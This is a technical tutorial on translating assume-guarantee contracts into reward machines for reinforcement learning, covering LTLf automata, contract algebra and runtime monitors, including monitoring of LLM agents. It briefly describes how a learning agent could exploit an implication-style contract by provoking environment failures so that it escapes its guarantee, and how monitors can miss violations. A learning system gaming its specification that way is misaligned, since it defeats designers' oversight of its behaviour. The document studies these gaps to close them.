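# Translating Assume-Guarantee Contracts into Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning

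## Reinforcement learning, event traces and reward machines

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A designer may want the agent to meet a requirement that applies only while its environment satisfies an assumption. For example, a warehouse robot must deliver its parcels provided that people keep out of its aisle. The designer also wants to know when the assumption has been broken, because from then on a missed delivery is no longer the robot's failure. Engineers write such conditional requirements as assume-guarantee contracts. One way to train an agent on them is with a reward machine, a small finite-state machine that outputs the agent's rewards.

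### The environment and its labels

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), with a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions Act and, for every state s and action a, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to each next state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A reward function r(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step. The learning algorithm has no access to P. In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) instead give it a simulator, which may be the real robot, with two operations, resetting to a starting state and taking one step.

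A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of choosing action a in state s. The return from step t is rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy maximises the expected return from every state.

Q-learning is a simple algorithm for finding one. It keeps a table Q(s, a) of estimates, each for the return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. After a step from s to s′ with reward r it corrects one entry:

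Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, and the max term drops out if s′ ends the episode. Once the table is accurate, taking the action with the highest entry in each state is optimal. Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning it can learn from steps produced by any behaviour, not just by the policy it is estimating.

Rules about parcels and aisles need a coarser vocabulary than states, which may be only camera pixels. The designer therefore fixes a set AP of atomic propositions, such as "door open", and writes a labelling function L(s, a, s′) that returns the step's label, which is the set of propositions true at that step. The sequence of labels along a run is its trace, and an MDP together with AP and L is a labelled MDP. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) let the label depend on the whole step, not just the state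 it ends in, so that propositions can describe events such as movement. Since the reward will depend only on labels, a mistake in L, such as a sensor missing the parcel, directly affects what the agent learns.

### A task that needs a memory

As an example, a robot moves along a corridor of three cells, with a depot on the left, a hall in the middle and a customer's door on the right. The state is the robot's cell, and the robot starts in the hall. The actions are left and right, and pushing against an end wall leaves the robot where it is. A step has the label {parcel} if it ends at the depot, {door} if it ends at the door, and the empty label ∅ if it ends in the hall. The task is to collect the parcel and then deliver it, for a reward of 1.

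If the robot goes straight to the door, its only step is (hall, right, door), and it should receive a reward of 0. If it goes to the depot first and then back through the hall, its last step is also (hall, right, door), but it should receive a reward of 1. A function of s, a and s′ cannot return both rewards, because its inputs are the same in both cases.

Rewarding visits to the depot as well does not solve this problem, whatever the reward values. Taking the highest-valued action in each state is optimal in any MDP, so for every reward function on these three cells (with γ below 1), some optimal policy always turns the same way in the hall. The robot then never reaches the door if it always turns left, or the depot if it always turns right, so the policy needs memory, as the reward does.

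Jothimurugan and colleagues make the same point with a trip to a target and back, where the right reward along the path depends on which leg the agent is on. Camacho and colleagues define a non-Markovian reward function as one that takes the whole history of states and actions as its argument, and the solution as a strategy that maps histories to actions. There are far too many histories to store in a table. But in the corridor, one bit is enough to record what matters, which is whether the robot has been to the depot yet. A designer could add that bit to the state by hand. With longer rules it is harder to see which bits are needed, and it helps to derive them from a formula.

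### From a formula to an automaton

Linear temporal logic on finite traces, LTLf, is a language for such rules. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, build its formulas from propositions, the connectives "not" and "and", and two temporal operators, next (○) and until. At step i of a trace whose last step is n:

- a proposition holds if it belongs to the label of step i;
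- ○φ holds if i < n and φ holds at step i + 1;
- φ until ψ holds if ψ holds at some step j, with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j.

"Eventually φ", written ◇φ, is short for "true until φ". "Always φ", written □φ, is short for ¬◇¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first step. The parcel task can be written as ◇(parcel ∧ ◇door).

Some formulas behave differently when traces are finite. At the last step, ○φ is false for every φ, so LTLf also has a weak next, ¬○¬φ, which is true there. On an infinite trace, □◇φ means that φ keeps recurring, but on a finite trace it means only that φ holds at the last step. A designer therefore cannot use □◇φ in LTLf to require that a robot keep returning to its charger.

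A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) can check whether a trace satisfies an LTLf formula by reading the trace one label at a time. A DFA is a tuple (Z, 2^AP, z₀, δ, Acc), where Z is a finite set of states, 2^AP is the alphabet of all possible labels, z₀ is the initial state, δ is a transition function that maps a state and a label to the next state, and Acc ⊆ Z is the set of accepting states. The DFA accepts a trace if the state after the last label is in Acc. Every LTLf formula has a DFA that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it.

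For short formulas the translation works on paper. In the construction that *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) describes, each state of the automaton is itself a formula, and reading a label produces the successor formula. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) calls the rewriting "progression": the new formula expresses what remains to be satisfied after the history so far. A proposition becomes true or false according to the current label. ◇φ becomes "φ progressed, or ◇φ", because φ either comes good starting now or must do so later, and □φ becomes "φ progressed, and □φ". (The next operator needs more care, since there may be no next step. The same paper uses ◇true for "the trace goes on" and □false for "the trace has ended".)

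Start with z₀ = ◇(parcel ∧ ◇door). One step of progression gives

(parcel ∧ (door ∨ ◇door)) ∨ ◇(parcel ∧ ◇door)

in which the label decides the first "parcel" and the first "door". If the label lacks "parcel", the left half is false and the original formula comes back: the automaton stays in z₀. If the label has "parcel" but not "door", what remains is ◇door ∨ ◇(parcel ∧ ◇door). The second part implies the first, so this is just ◇door; call it z₁. If the label has both, the result is true; call it z₂. The corridor never produces that label, but δ must cover it anyway. From z₁, any label with "door" leads to z₂ and every other label leaves z₁ unchanged. From z₂ nothing changes any more. Only z₂ accepts, because the other two formulas still demand an event.

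If the designer had also required □¬collision, a label containing "collision" would have turned the whole formula into false, a state with no transitions to other states.

Larger formulas can require much more computation to translate. In *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi first build a nondeterministic automaton and then make it deterministic, and each step can cause an exponential blowup in the worst case. In practice, designers use software for this. *Lecture 2*, Alechina and Logan's teaching slides on reward machines, lists Spot, LTLf2DFA and Lydia among the available tools.

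### The reward machine and the product

*Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced reward machines, with labels on environment states and rewards on pairs of machine states. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022) tidied the definition, gave the machine terminal states and added a learning method called counterfactual experience.

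Their simple reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩ over a set of propositions AP:

- U is a finite set of states and u₀ ∈ U is the initial one;
- F is a set of terminal states, disjoint from U, in which the episode ends;
- δᵤ takes a state in U and a label to the next state, in U or F;
- δᵣ takes a state in U and a label to a real number, the reward.

(The general version outputs a reward function over s, a and s′ in place of a number. Rewards that depend only on the trace do not need it.)

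Camacho and colleagues showed how to turn a DFA into a reward machine by keeping its states and transitions and giving the reward on every transition into an accepting state. One machine can handle several formulas, each with its own reward, by running their DFAs in parallel and summing the rewards. Once the parcel automaton reaches z₂ it stays there, so a machine built this way would give the reward again at every later step. In their coffee delivery example, Camacho and colleagues prevent a second reward by adding a clause to the formula that allows the agent to reach the office after getting coffee only at the final step. When the task ends on completion, it is simpler to make the accepting state terminal.

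For the corridor this gives U = {u₀, u₁} and F = {t}. In u₀ the machine waits for "parcel" and pays 0. In u₁ it waits for "door", and on seeing it pays 1 and moves to t. (The impossible label {parcel, door} leads from u₀ straight to t, also with a payment of 1.) Here is a robot that blunders to the door first:

| Step | Move | Label | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hall to door | {door} | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
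| 2 | door to hall | ∅ | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 3 | hall to depot | {parcel} | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | depot to hall | ∅ | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 5 | hall to door | {door} | u₁ → t | 1 |

Steps 1 and 5 are the same environment transition, but the machine gives a reward of 0 at step 1 and 1 at step 5. With γ = 0.9, the return from the start is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The direct route through the depot takes only three steps, so its discounted return is higher, at 0.81.

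This reward is still non-Markovian over the cells alone, but it is Markovian on the product, whose states are pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a machine state. From (s, u), action a leads to (s′, u′) with probability P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and with probability 0 otherwise. The reward for that step is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). Neither expression depends on anything before the current pair, because u already records whatever the reward needs from the past. The product is therefore an ordinary MDP, and any policy on it earns the same expected return as it would in the original environment with the machine running alongside. In the corridor, the optimal policy goes left in (hall, u₀) and right in (hall, u₁), which no policy on cells alone could do.

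The agent must read u as well as s, so the table grows from |S| × |Act| entries to |S| × |U| × |Act|. If the DFA is doubly exponential in the size of the formula, so is the product. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a finite machine cannot express a reward that depends on an unbounded count, such as how often the agent has visited a state. LTLf can express even less. For example, no LTLf formula expresses "the trace has even length", although a two-state DFA can. Alechina and Logan point to newer machines with a stack or counters that can express more, but duties of the form "collect, then deliver" or "never collide" do not need them.

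### Counterfactual experience

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can run on the product, but treating the pairs as unrelated states wastes information. Suppose the robot's first step is (hall, right, door) while the machine is in u₀. Ordinary Q-learning records only that going right in u₀ gave a reward of 0. But because the designer wrote the machine, the algorithm can also look up that the same step in u₁ would have given a reward of 1 and ended the episode.

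Counterfactual experience, as Toro Icarte and colleagues define it, does this lookup at every step. After the environment moves from s to s′ under action a, the algorithm goes through every machine state ū in U, computes the reward δᵣ(ū, L(s, a, s′)) and the next machine state δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′)), and updates Q(s, ū, a) as if the machine had been in ū. If the Q-table starts at zero and α = 0.5, the entry for going right in (hall, u₁) rises to 0.5 after that first step, before the robot has touched a parcel. Without the extra updates, the entry would stay at 0 until the first complete delivery, and on a task with many stages, a randomly exploring agent may take a very long time to complete one.

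These invented experiences are valid because P(s′ | s, a) does not depend on u, so the observed step is a fair sample of what would have happened with the machine in any other state. If carrying a parcel made the robot slip more often, the load would have to be part of s, or the updates for u₁ would be wrong. The learner must also be off-policy, since the updates describe situations it was not in. Q-learning is off-policy, and so are deep variants that learn from a buffer of stored steps, to which the algorithm adds the invented experiences.

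The 2018 paper already contained the idea as Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which keeps a separate value function for each machine state. When the value functions are stored in tables, the two methods make identical updates. Camacho and colleagues compared QRM with Q-learning on the product in two grid worlds and one continuous environment, running each method 30 times per environment, and found a large advantage for QRM. But their agents had several tasks to learn, and QRM used each step to update the machines of all the tasks, so some of that advantage comes from sharing between tasks and would not carry over to an agent with a single machine.

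## What an assume-guarantee contract requires

The corridor robot had to deliver its parcel unconditionally, and nothing in the corridor could stop it. If the corridor has a door that someone else operates, the same requirement is unreasonable, because the robot can't get through if the door stays locked. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) describes the same problem for a queue, a circuit that stores values from a sender and passes them to a receiver. If the receiver changes its acknowledgement signal at the wrong moment, real hardware can behave unpredictably, so a specification that requires the queue to work whatever the receiver does would be difficult or impossible to implement.

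### Contracts as sets of behaviours

A behaviour is one complete history of a system, such as the trace of a learning robot's finished run. *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) treats a component as the set of behaviours it can display, and a property as the set of behaviours someone considers acceptable. A component M satisfies a property P if M ⊆ P. When components M and M′ run together, the combined system is M ∩ M′, because only behaviours that both allow can occur.

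The usual definition of a contract comes from Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, restate it for language-model agents that call software tools. A contract is a triple (V, A, G), where V is a set of variables (here, atomic propositions) and A and G are sets of behaviours over V. A is the assumption on the environment and G is the guarantee that the component owes. Writing ¬A for the behaviours outside A:

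- a component M implements the contract if M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A;
- an environment E is valid if E ⊆ A;
- the contract is consistent if G ∪ ¬A is non-empty, so that it has an implementation;
- the contract is compatible if A is non-empty, so that it has a valid environment.

When V is clear, the contract is the pair (A, G). Incer Romeo says that M implements the contract if M ∩ E ⊆ G for every valid environment E. This is equivalent to the first condition because the largest valid environment is A, and M ∩ A ⊆ G means that every behaviour of M lies in G or outside A.

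Consistency and compatibility are weak requirements. Suppose G is empty, so no run can meet the guarantee. If some run violates A, then G ∪ ¬A is non-empty and the contract is still consistent, although no component that can run in a valid environment implements it. Even a large set of acceptable traces does not show that a robot can keep its trace within the set, because the trace also depends on the environment.

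Different guarantees can define the same contract. Adding behaviours outside A to G changes neither the valid environments nor the implementations, so a designer can add all of them and write the contract as (A, G ∪ ¬A). Incer Romeo calls this the saturated, or canonical, form. It simplifies the algebra but hides a distinction that a monitor needs, between runs in which the robot met G and runs that are included only because the environment violated A. Runs of the second kind satisfy the contract vacuously.

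### The robot and the door

The example from here on is a delivery robot that can ask for a door to open. It has four propositions:

- "req": the robot requests the door;
- "open": the door is open;
- "hit": the robot strikes the closed door;
- "del": the robot delivers its parcel.

The contract is

A = □(req → ¬○¬open)

G = (¬hit) until del

A is the assumption that the door is open one step after each request. It uses the weak next operator, so a request on the last step counts as answered, even though the door has no chance to respond. With the ordinary next operator, a robot could make A false, and so escape its guarantee, by making a request on the last step.

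G requires that a delivery happen and that no hit come before it. A hit in the same step as the delivery, or later, does not violate G.

The run {req}, {open}, {del} satisfies both A and G. The run {req}, {open}, ∅ satisfies A but not G, since the door opened but the robot never delivered. The run {req}, ∅, ∅ satisfies neither, but the robot is not at fault because the door never opened.

The robot controls "req" and the door controls "open". But "hit" depends on both, because the same forward movement is a hit only if the door is shut.

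### Refinement and composition

One contract refines another if it can safely replace it. In Incer Romeo's definition, C = (A, G) refines C′ = (A′, G′), written C ≤ C′, if every valid environment of C′ is valid for C and every implementation of C implements C′. In terms of sets, this means

A′ ⊆ A and G ∪ ¬A ⊆ G′ ∪ ¬A′

For example, suppose a second robot has the same guarantee but assumes only that the door opens within two steps of a request. Its contract refines the original one. Any door that opens at the next step also opens within two, so the second robot works wherever the original robot does.

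Composition gives the contract of a system built from two components. Incer Romeo defines C ∥ C′ as the smallest contract in the refinement order that meets three conditions. Any implementation of C together with any implementation of C′ must implement the composite. Any implementation of C together with any valid environment of the composite must form a valid environment for C′, and the same must hold with C and C′ exchanged. He credits the definition to a composition axiom of Abadi and Lamport. For saturated contracts it gives

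C ∥ C′ = ( (A ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(G ∩ G′), G ∩ G′ )

The guarantee is what one would expect, but the assumption is larger than A ∩ A′, and therefore weaker, because the outside world no longer has to provide what the components provide for each other. Let X be the composite assumption. The first component may display any behaviour in G, so ensuring the second component's assumption requires X ∩ G ⊆ A′, or equivalently X ⊆ A′ ∪ ¬G. By symmetry, X ⊆ A ∪ ¬G′. The smallest contract in the order has the largest assumption, so X is the intersection of these two bounds. Expanding the intersection gives the formula, because ¬G ⊆ A and ¬G′ ⊆ A′ in saturated form.

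Suppose the door's controller has a contract of its own: it assumes P, that the power stays on, and guarantees A, that the door opens after each request. After saturation, composing it with the robot's contract gives the assumption

P ∪ (A ∩ ¬G)

and the guarantee (G ∪ ¬A) ∩ (A ∪ ¬P). The robot's assumption about the door has gone, and what the system needs from outside is electricity. The extra piece, A ∩ ¬G, contains the runs in which the door answers every request and the robot still fails. A correct robot never produces such a run, so allowing it costs nothing. If the power does stay on, the composite guarantee reduces to A ∩ G: the door opens and the robot delivers.

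The composite contract still includes requests and door positions, which don't matter to a customer who only wants parcels. Removing such internal variables is hard for temporal formulas. In *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026) write that, to their knowledge, no method existed for computing a composite temporal contract over the external variables alone. They provide one for GR(1), a class of formulas that combine initial conditions, conditions that always hold and conditions that keep recurring over an infinite trace. In their emergency-braking example, composition removes five internal variables from a chain of three components. The method is sound but not always exact, so the resulting contract may have stronger assumptions about the environment, or weaker guarantees, than necessary.

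### Three readings of the same contract

Whether a run lies in G ∪ ¬A depends only on whether A and G are true of the finished run. The order of events makes no difference. For a monitor that follows the robot step by step, order can matter, and the designer has to choose between three readings of the contract:

- **Implication.** The finished run satisfies G or violates A.
- **Conjunction.** The finished run satisfies both A and G.
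- **As long as.** G holds for as long as A has held. Abadi and Lamport also define a stricter form, in which G must hold at least one step longer than A.

An exact definition of "as long as" must specify when an unfinished run satisfies a property. Abadi and Lamport count a prefix as satisfying a formula if some continuation of the prefix satisfies it. A run then meets the "as long as" reading if it satisfies the implication and if every prefix that satisfies A also satisfies G. In the strict form, whenever the first n steps satisfy A, the first n + 1 steps must satisfy G. With n = 0, this means that the first step must satisfy G whatever the environment does.

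Abadi and Lamport define their terms for infinite runs. We adapt their definitions to the robot by using finite continuations and stopping the comparison at the last step of the run.

Tsay (2000), in *Compositional Verification in Linear-Time Temporal Logic*, writes both forms as conditions to check at each step. For the door, the assumption's condition at a given step is "if the previous step had a request, the door is open now". The guarantee's condition is "there is no hit now, unless a delivery has happened by now". Under "as long as", the guarantee's condition must hold now if the assumption's condition has held at every step up to and including this one. Under the strict form, it must hold now if the assumption's condition held at every earlier step. The two forms differ only in whether the current step counts. (The requirement that a delivery eventually happens needs a separate check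 at the end of the run, and applies only if A held throughout.)

Let a be the step at which the door is first shut immediately after a request. The assumption A breaks at this step because no continuation can then satisfy it. Let g be the step of the first hit before any delivery, with g = ∞ if there is none. If A never breaks, every reading requires the robot to satisfy G. If A does break, implication accepts the run and conjunction rejects it, whatever the robot did. "As long as" accepts the run if g ≥ a, and the strict form accepts it if g > a.

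Three short runs are enough to separate them:

| Trace | What happens | Implication | As long as | Strict form | Conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅, {hit}, {req}, ∅ | The robot hits the door; later the door fails a request | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| {req}, {hit} | The door fails a request at the very step at which the robot hits it | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
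| {req}, ∅, {hit} | The door fails a request; later the robot hits it | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |

The conjunction A ∧ G is a poor requirement to place on a robot, because a broken door counts as the robot's failure even if the robot did everything right. The robot can also keep A true by never making a request, but that does not get it through the door. However, A ∧ G is the right target for someone who builds both the robot and the door. Abadi and Lamport describe a complete system in this way, as the conjunction of the specifications of its parts.

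Implication gives the wrong result on the first run in the table. The robot drove into a door that it had not asked to open, before the door had any fault, but implication excuses the robot because the door became faulty later. Abadi and Lamport used implication in their earlier work, *Composing Specifications* (1993). In a later note on the paper, Lamport recalls that implication admitted behaviours that no correct implementation could allow. They first repaired this with an extra operator that extracted the "realizable part" of a specification, but he came to regard the operator as a mistake, and the stricter form replaced this approach.

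Xiao and colleagues still use implication, however, when they score a recorded run. They treat the contract as inactive whenever A is false of the whole trace, so they would record no failure against the agent for the first run in the table. Their online monitor would have caught the hit when it happened, because the assumption had not yet been violated.

Abadi and Lamport do not regard this gap as a practical danger. They argue that implication and the strict form allow the same implementations, because a system could exploit the extra freedom only by predicting that its environment will fail. This argument is reasonable for a circuit that has to work in any environment, but less reassuring for a reinforcement learner, which may practise thousands of times with the same simulated door and learn how often the door fails. This robot also decides how many requests to make, so it can give the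 door more chances to fail.

### When both fail at the same step

The run {req}, {hit} is harder to judge. The robot requests the door, drives forward assuming it will open, and hits it because it stays closed. Under "as long as", only the door has failed. The strict form also counts the collision as the robot's failure, because A held through step 1 and G therefore had to hold through step 2.

According to Abadi and Lamport, the two forms are equivalent if A and G are orthogonal, meaning that no single step can make both false. They expect orthogonality when each specification can become false only through a change in its own component's outputs, and no step changes the outputs of two components at once. But whether a forward movement is a "hit" depends on the door, so "hit" is not an output of the robot alone.

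This also undermines the claim that implication and the strict form allow the same implementations. A robot that requests the door, drives through at the next step and delivers will satisfy the implication on every run without predicting anything, because it meets G if the door works and A is false if the door fails. But it violates the strict form whenever the door fails. A more careful robot can do better only if it sees the door's position before it commits to moving. If the door and the robot move at the same time, any attempt to go through may end in a hit, so the robot can be sure of meeting the strict form's ban on hits only by staying away from the door.

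Tsay gives a similar example with two counters, x and y. One process increases x only while x < y + 1, and the other increases y only while y < x + 1, so the counters never differ by more than 1. But the first process cannot strictly guarantee x ≤ y + 1, because an arbitrary environment could lower y and break the guarantee in a single step. Tsay therefore uses the weaker "as long as" form with the assumption that y never decreases, so an environment that breaks the guarantee must also break the assumption.

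He advises checking first whether the guarantee involves a variable that the environment controls. If the environment can falsify the guarantee, the designer should look for an assumption that the environment would have to break to do so, and then use the "as long as" form. The door contract nearly fits this pattern. If the robot drives only at the step after a request, it can hit the door only if the door breaks A. For a single robot, "as long as" therefore seems the fairest reading. A designer who prefers the strict form can rewrite the guarantee in terms of what the robot controls, for example "never drive at a door last seen shut".

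Even the strict form requires nothing of the robot after the assumption fails. In the last run of the table, the robot has a whole step to notice that the door is shut but hits it anyway. All the readings except conjunction accept this run. A designer who wants to rule it out needs a separate contract that bans driving at a door last seen shut and makes no assumption about the door.

### Components that rely on each other

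The strict form matters when two components each assume what the other guarantees. Abadi and Lamport's 1993 paper gives a simple case in which each system's output is the other's input. One system guarantees never to send a "1", assuming that it never receives a "2". The other guarantees never to send a "2", assuming that it never receives a "1". Without the strict form, these two contracts don't imply that neither system will ever send its forbidden value.

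This does not follow under implication. If both systems send their forbidden values, both assumptions are false, so both contracts count as satisfied. The composition formula gives the same result. Let G₁ and G₂ be the two guarantees, so the contracts are (G₂, G₁) and (G₁, G₂). After saturation, the composite guarantee contains the runs in which G₁ and G₂ both hold and the runs in which both fail. The composite assumption is that at least one of G₁ and G₂ holds. No outside environment can ensure this, because both guarantees are about the components themselves.

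The wording "as long as" removes most of the problem but leaves the case in which both fail at the same step. Suppose two delivery robots each promise to stay out of a narrow passage as long as the other does. They can enter at the same moment, collide, and still meet their contracts.

Under the strict form, the conclusion does follow by induction on the number of steps. At step 1, both guarantees must hold regardless of the environment. If both have held through step n, then each component's assumption has held through step n, so each guarantee must hold through step n + 1. Both guarantees therefore hold at every step. Tsay states this as a theorem and attributes the principle to Misra and Chandy. He points out that the reasoning only looks circular, since each guarantee depends at each step on whether the other held at earlier steps.

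The induction works only for safety properties, which can be violated only at some definite step. Abadi and Lamport's 1995 paper shows this with two processes that share variables c and d, both initially 0. One process repeatedly copies d into c, and the other copies c into d. If each guarantees that its variable is always 0, assuming the same of the other, the combined system keeps both at 0. If each instead guarantees that its variable is eventually 1, assuming the same of the other, both processes still meet their contracts, since each would copy a 1 if it ever read one. But together they leave both variables at 0 forever. No step is the first violation, so the strict form has no step to rule out.

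The robot's guarantee combines a safety property, "no hit before delivery", with a requirement that is not a safety property, "a delivery happens". If two robots each guarantee to deliver provided that the other delivers, both can wait until the run ends and still satisfy their contracts, because both assumptions are then false.

Abadi and Lamport's Composition Theorem extends the induction to any number of components with an outside environment. Each component's assumption must follow from the outside assumption and the safety parts of the components' guarantees, which in practice restricts the components' assumptions to safety properties. Simultaneous changes also need attention. For example, in the representation Abadi and Lamport usually prefer, proving that two queues of length N in series work as one queue of length 2N + 1 requires the extra condition that different components never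 change their outputs at the same time. As of 1995, they had applied the theorem only to toy examples.

Under Tsay's one-way rule for "eventually" properties, one component may rely on another's guarantee that something will eventually happen, provided that the second does not rely on such a guarantee from the first. He gives the example of network protocols, where an upper layer depends on the lower layer to eventually do its work, but the lower layer does not wait for the upper one. A delivery robot could likewise assume that a lift will eventually arrive, provided that the lift's contract does not assume that the robot will eventually deliver.

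## Judging assumptions and guarantees before a run is over

To apply the "as long as" reading while the robot is moving, a program has to find the step at which the door breaks A and the step at which the robot breaks G. LTLf does not give these steps directly, because it defines truth only for complete traces. For example, neither the trace ∅, a single uneventful step, nor the trace {hit} satisfies G = (¬hit) until del, because neither contains a delivery. But the robot can still satisfy G after ∅ by making the delivery, whereas after {hit} it no longer can.

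### Four verdicts

Runtime verification is the study of monitors, programs that read a trace as it grows and report what it already settles. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, monitor business processes, where every case eventually ends. They adopt four verdicts from earlier work on infinite traces. On a prefix u, a formula φ is

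- permanently satisfied if u satisfies φ and so does every continuation of u;
- currently satisfied if u satisfies φ but some continuation does not;
- currently violated if u does not satisfy φ but some continuation does;
- permanently violated if neither u nor any continuation satisfies φ.

A "current" verdict is the one that would become final if the run stopped now.

A DFA for φ determines all four verdicts. After reading u, the DFA is in some state z, and the continuations of u correspond to the paths from z. The verdict therefore depends only on z, so the designer can compute it for every state before any run begins. If no path from z leads to an accepting state (counting z itself as reachable), φ is permanently violated. If no path leads to a non-accepting state, φ is permanently satisfied. Otherwise both outcomes are still possible, and φ is currently satisfied if z is accepting and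 currently violated if not.

De Giacomo and colleagues call the result a coloured automaton. Earlier tools also coloured automata, but without a proof that the colours were right. De Giacomo and colleagues prove this by building one automaton for each of the four verdicts and showing that all four have the same states and transitions and differ only in which states accept. A single automaton with four colours can therefore replace them. The designer must keep the "trap" states, from which no accepting state is reachable, because a monitor needs them to report a permanent violation.

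The door contract needs two small automata, one for A = □(req → ¬○¬open) and one for G:

| State | What has happened | Accepting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | No request is waiting for an answer | yes | A currently satisfied |
| a₁ | The latest step contained a request | yes | A currently satisfied |
| a× | The door was shut right after a request | no | A permanently violated |
| g₀ | No delivery and no hit so far | no | G currently violated |
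| g✓ | A delivery came with no earlier hit | yes | G permanently satisfied |
| g× | A hit came before any delivery | no | G permanently violated |

From a₁, a label without "open" leads to a×. A label with "open" leads back to a₁ if it also contains a new request and to a₀ otherwise. State a₁ is accepting because a request on the last step counts as answered.

A is never permanently satisfied, because the robot can always make another request that the door might fail to meet. The monitor can report that the door has failed, but it can never confirm that the door will work for the rest of the run.

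Permanent verdicts do not change, as Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, proves for monitors of infinite runs. These monitors need only three verdicts (true, false and "?") because an infinite run has no last step, so there is no reason to ask what the verdict would be if the run stopped now.

Building the full DFA can take too much computation when the formula is large. Xiao and colleagues instead use progression to rewrite the formula after each event, and report a permanent violation when it simplifies to "false". Such a report is always correct, but it can come late. Suppose the remaining formula is ◇del ∧ □¬del. No continuation can satisfy it, but every step without a delivery leaves it unchanged. Simple rewriting would not reach "false" until a delivery occurred, whereas a coloured DFA would report the violation at once.

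### One value for the whole contract

A monitor for a contract runs both automata and has to combine their verdicts. Xiao and colleagues define the value of a contract on a prefix u as

- 1 ("idle") if A is permanently violated;
- 0 ("fail") if G is permanently violated and A is not;
- e ("active") otherwise.

When the run ends, the finished trace determines the final value, which is 1 if the trace violates A, 0 if it satisfies A but not G, and e if it satisfies both.

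A robot that delivers through a working door finishes with e, while 1 means that the environment broke the assumption and the contract no longer requires anything, so these values are not a score. The end values are necessary because some obligations stay open until the run ends. A robot that never hits the door and never delivers has the value e throughout the run, and only the end valuation changes it to 0.

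A monitor for several contracts reports an environment fault if any contract has the value 1, and an agent fault if any has the value 0. Both can happen on the same prefix, since one contract's assumption may fail while the agent breaks another contract's guarantee.

Although the verdicts on A and G are permanent once they are settled, the value of the contract is not. The earlier run in which the robot hits the door, and the door later fails a request, is an example:

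| Step | Label | A | G | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅ | currently satisfied | currently violated | e |
| 2 | {hit} | currently satisfied | permanently violated | 0 |
| 3 | {req} | currently satisfied | permanently violated | 0 |
| 4 | ∅ | permanently violated | permanently violated | 1 |

At step 4 the value changes from 0 to 1 because the definition checks A before G, regardless of which failed first. The end valuation is also 1, as it is under the implication reading.

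Xiao and colleagues supervise an agent online and block the first action that would give a contract the value 0, so this change cannot happen. They also prove that, for safety guarantees, the final value is 0 exactly when some prefix had the value 0, but only for runs that satisfy A. Nothing blocks the hit when a robot is learning, so the change can happen unless the designer ends the episode at the hit.

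A simple fix, which is not part of their definition, is to store the first value other than e and ignore later changes. For the door contract, this gives exactly the "as long as" reading. The monitor stores 0 if the hit comes first, and 1 if the door fails first or both happen at the same step. A designer who prefers the strict form can check G before A when both fail at once. Either way, a run that ends with nothing stored still needs the end valuation.

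### Which assumptions a monitor can catch

The door's assumption is easy to monitor because it is a safety property, so every violation happens at a definite step. But no finite prefix of an unending run can refute the assumption "the door eventually opens", ◇open, because the door could still open at the next step, however long it has been shut.

A co-safety property is the mirror image of a safety property: every satisfying run has a prefix that no continuation can spoil. Bollig calls a property monitorable if, from every prefix, some continuation leads to a definite verdict. He classifies several common forms of formula, and the same forms can express assumptions about the door:

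| Assumption on an unending run | Can a prefix refute it? | Can a prefix confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| □power: the power is always on | yes, for every violation | no |
| ○open: the door is open at the second step | yes, for every violation | yes |
| power until open: the power stays on until the door opens | only if the power fails first | yes |
| ◇open: the door eventually opens | no | yes |
| □◇open: the door keeps opening | no | no |

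All of these except the last are monitorable. But ◇open is monitorable only because a monitor can confirm it, and a monitor can never detect that this assumption has failed. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) therefore calls a property "good monitorable" if some finite prefix confirms it and "bad monitorable" if some finite prefix refutes it, leaving aside properties that are always true or always false.

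Even "bad monitorable" is too weak a condition for an assumption, because it requires only one refuting prefix. "Power until open" meets the condition because a power cut before the door opens refutes it. But if the power stays on and the door never opens, the assumption is false and the monitor never detects the violation. To guarantee that every violation is detected, the assumption must be a safety property. Liveness properties are at the other extreme, since every finite prefix can be extended to satisfy them. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) points out that a liveness property therefore has no refuting prefix, and that many of the liveness properties engineers commonly verify have no confirming prefix either.

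Training episodes end, so a monitor can always check the assumption on the last step. For example, the DFA for □(req → ◇open), "every request is eventually answered", has two states, one with a request waiting and one without. Each is reachable from the other, so the verdict switches between currently satisfied and currently violated and never becomes permanent. Xiao and colleagues handle guarantees with unbounded responses like this one by checking them at the end of the session, and the same check works for an assumption.

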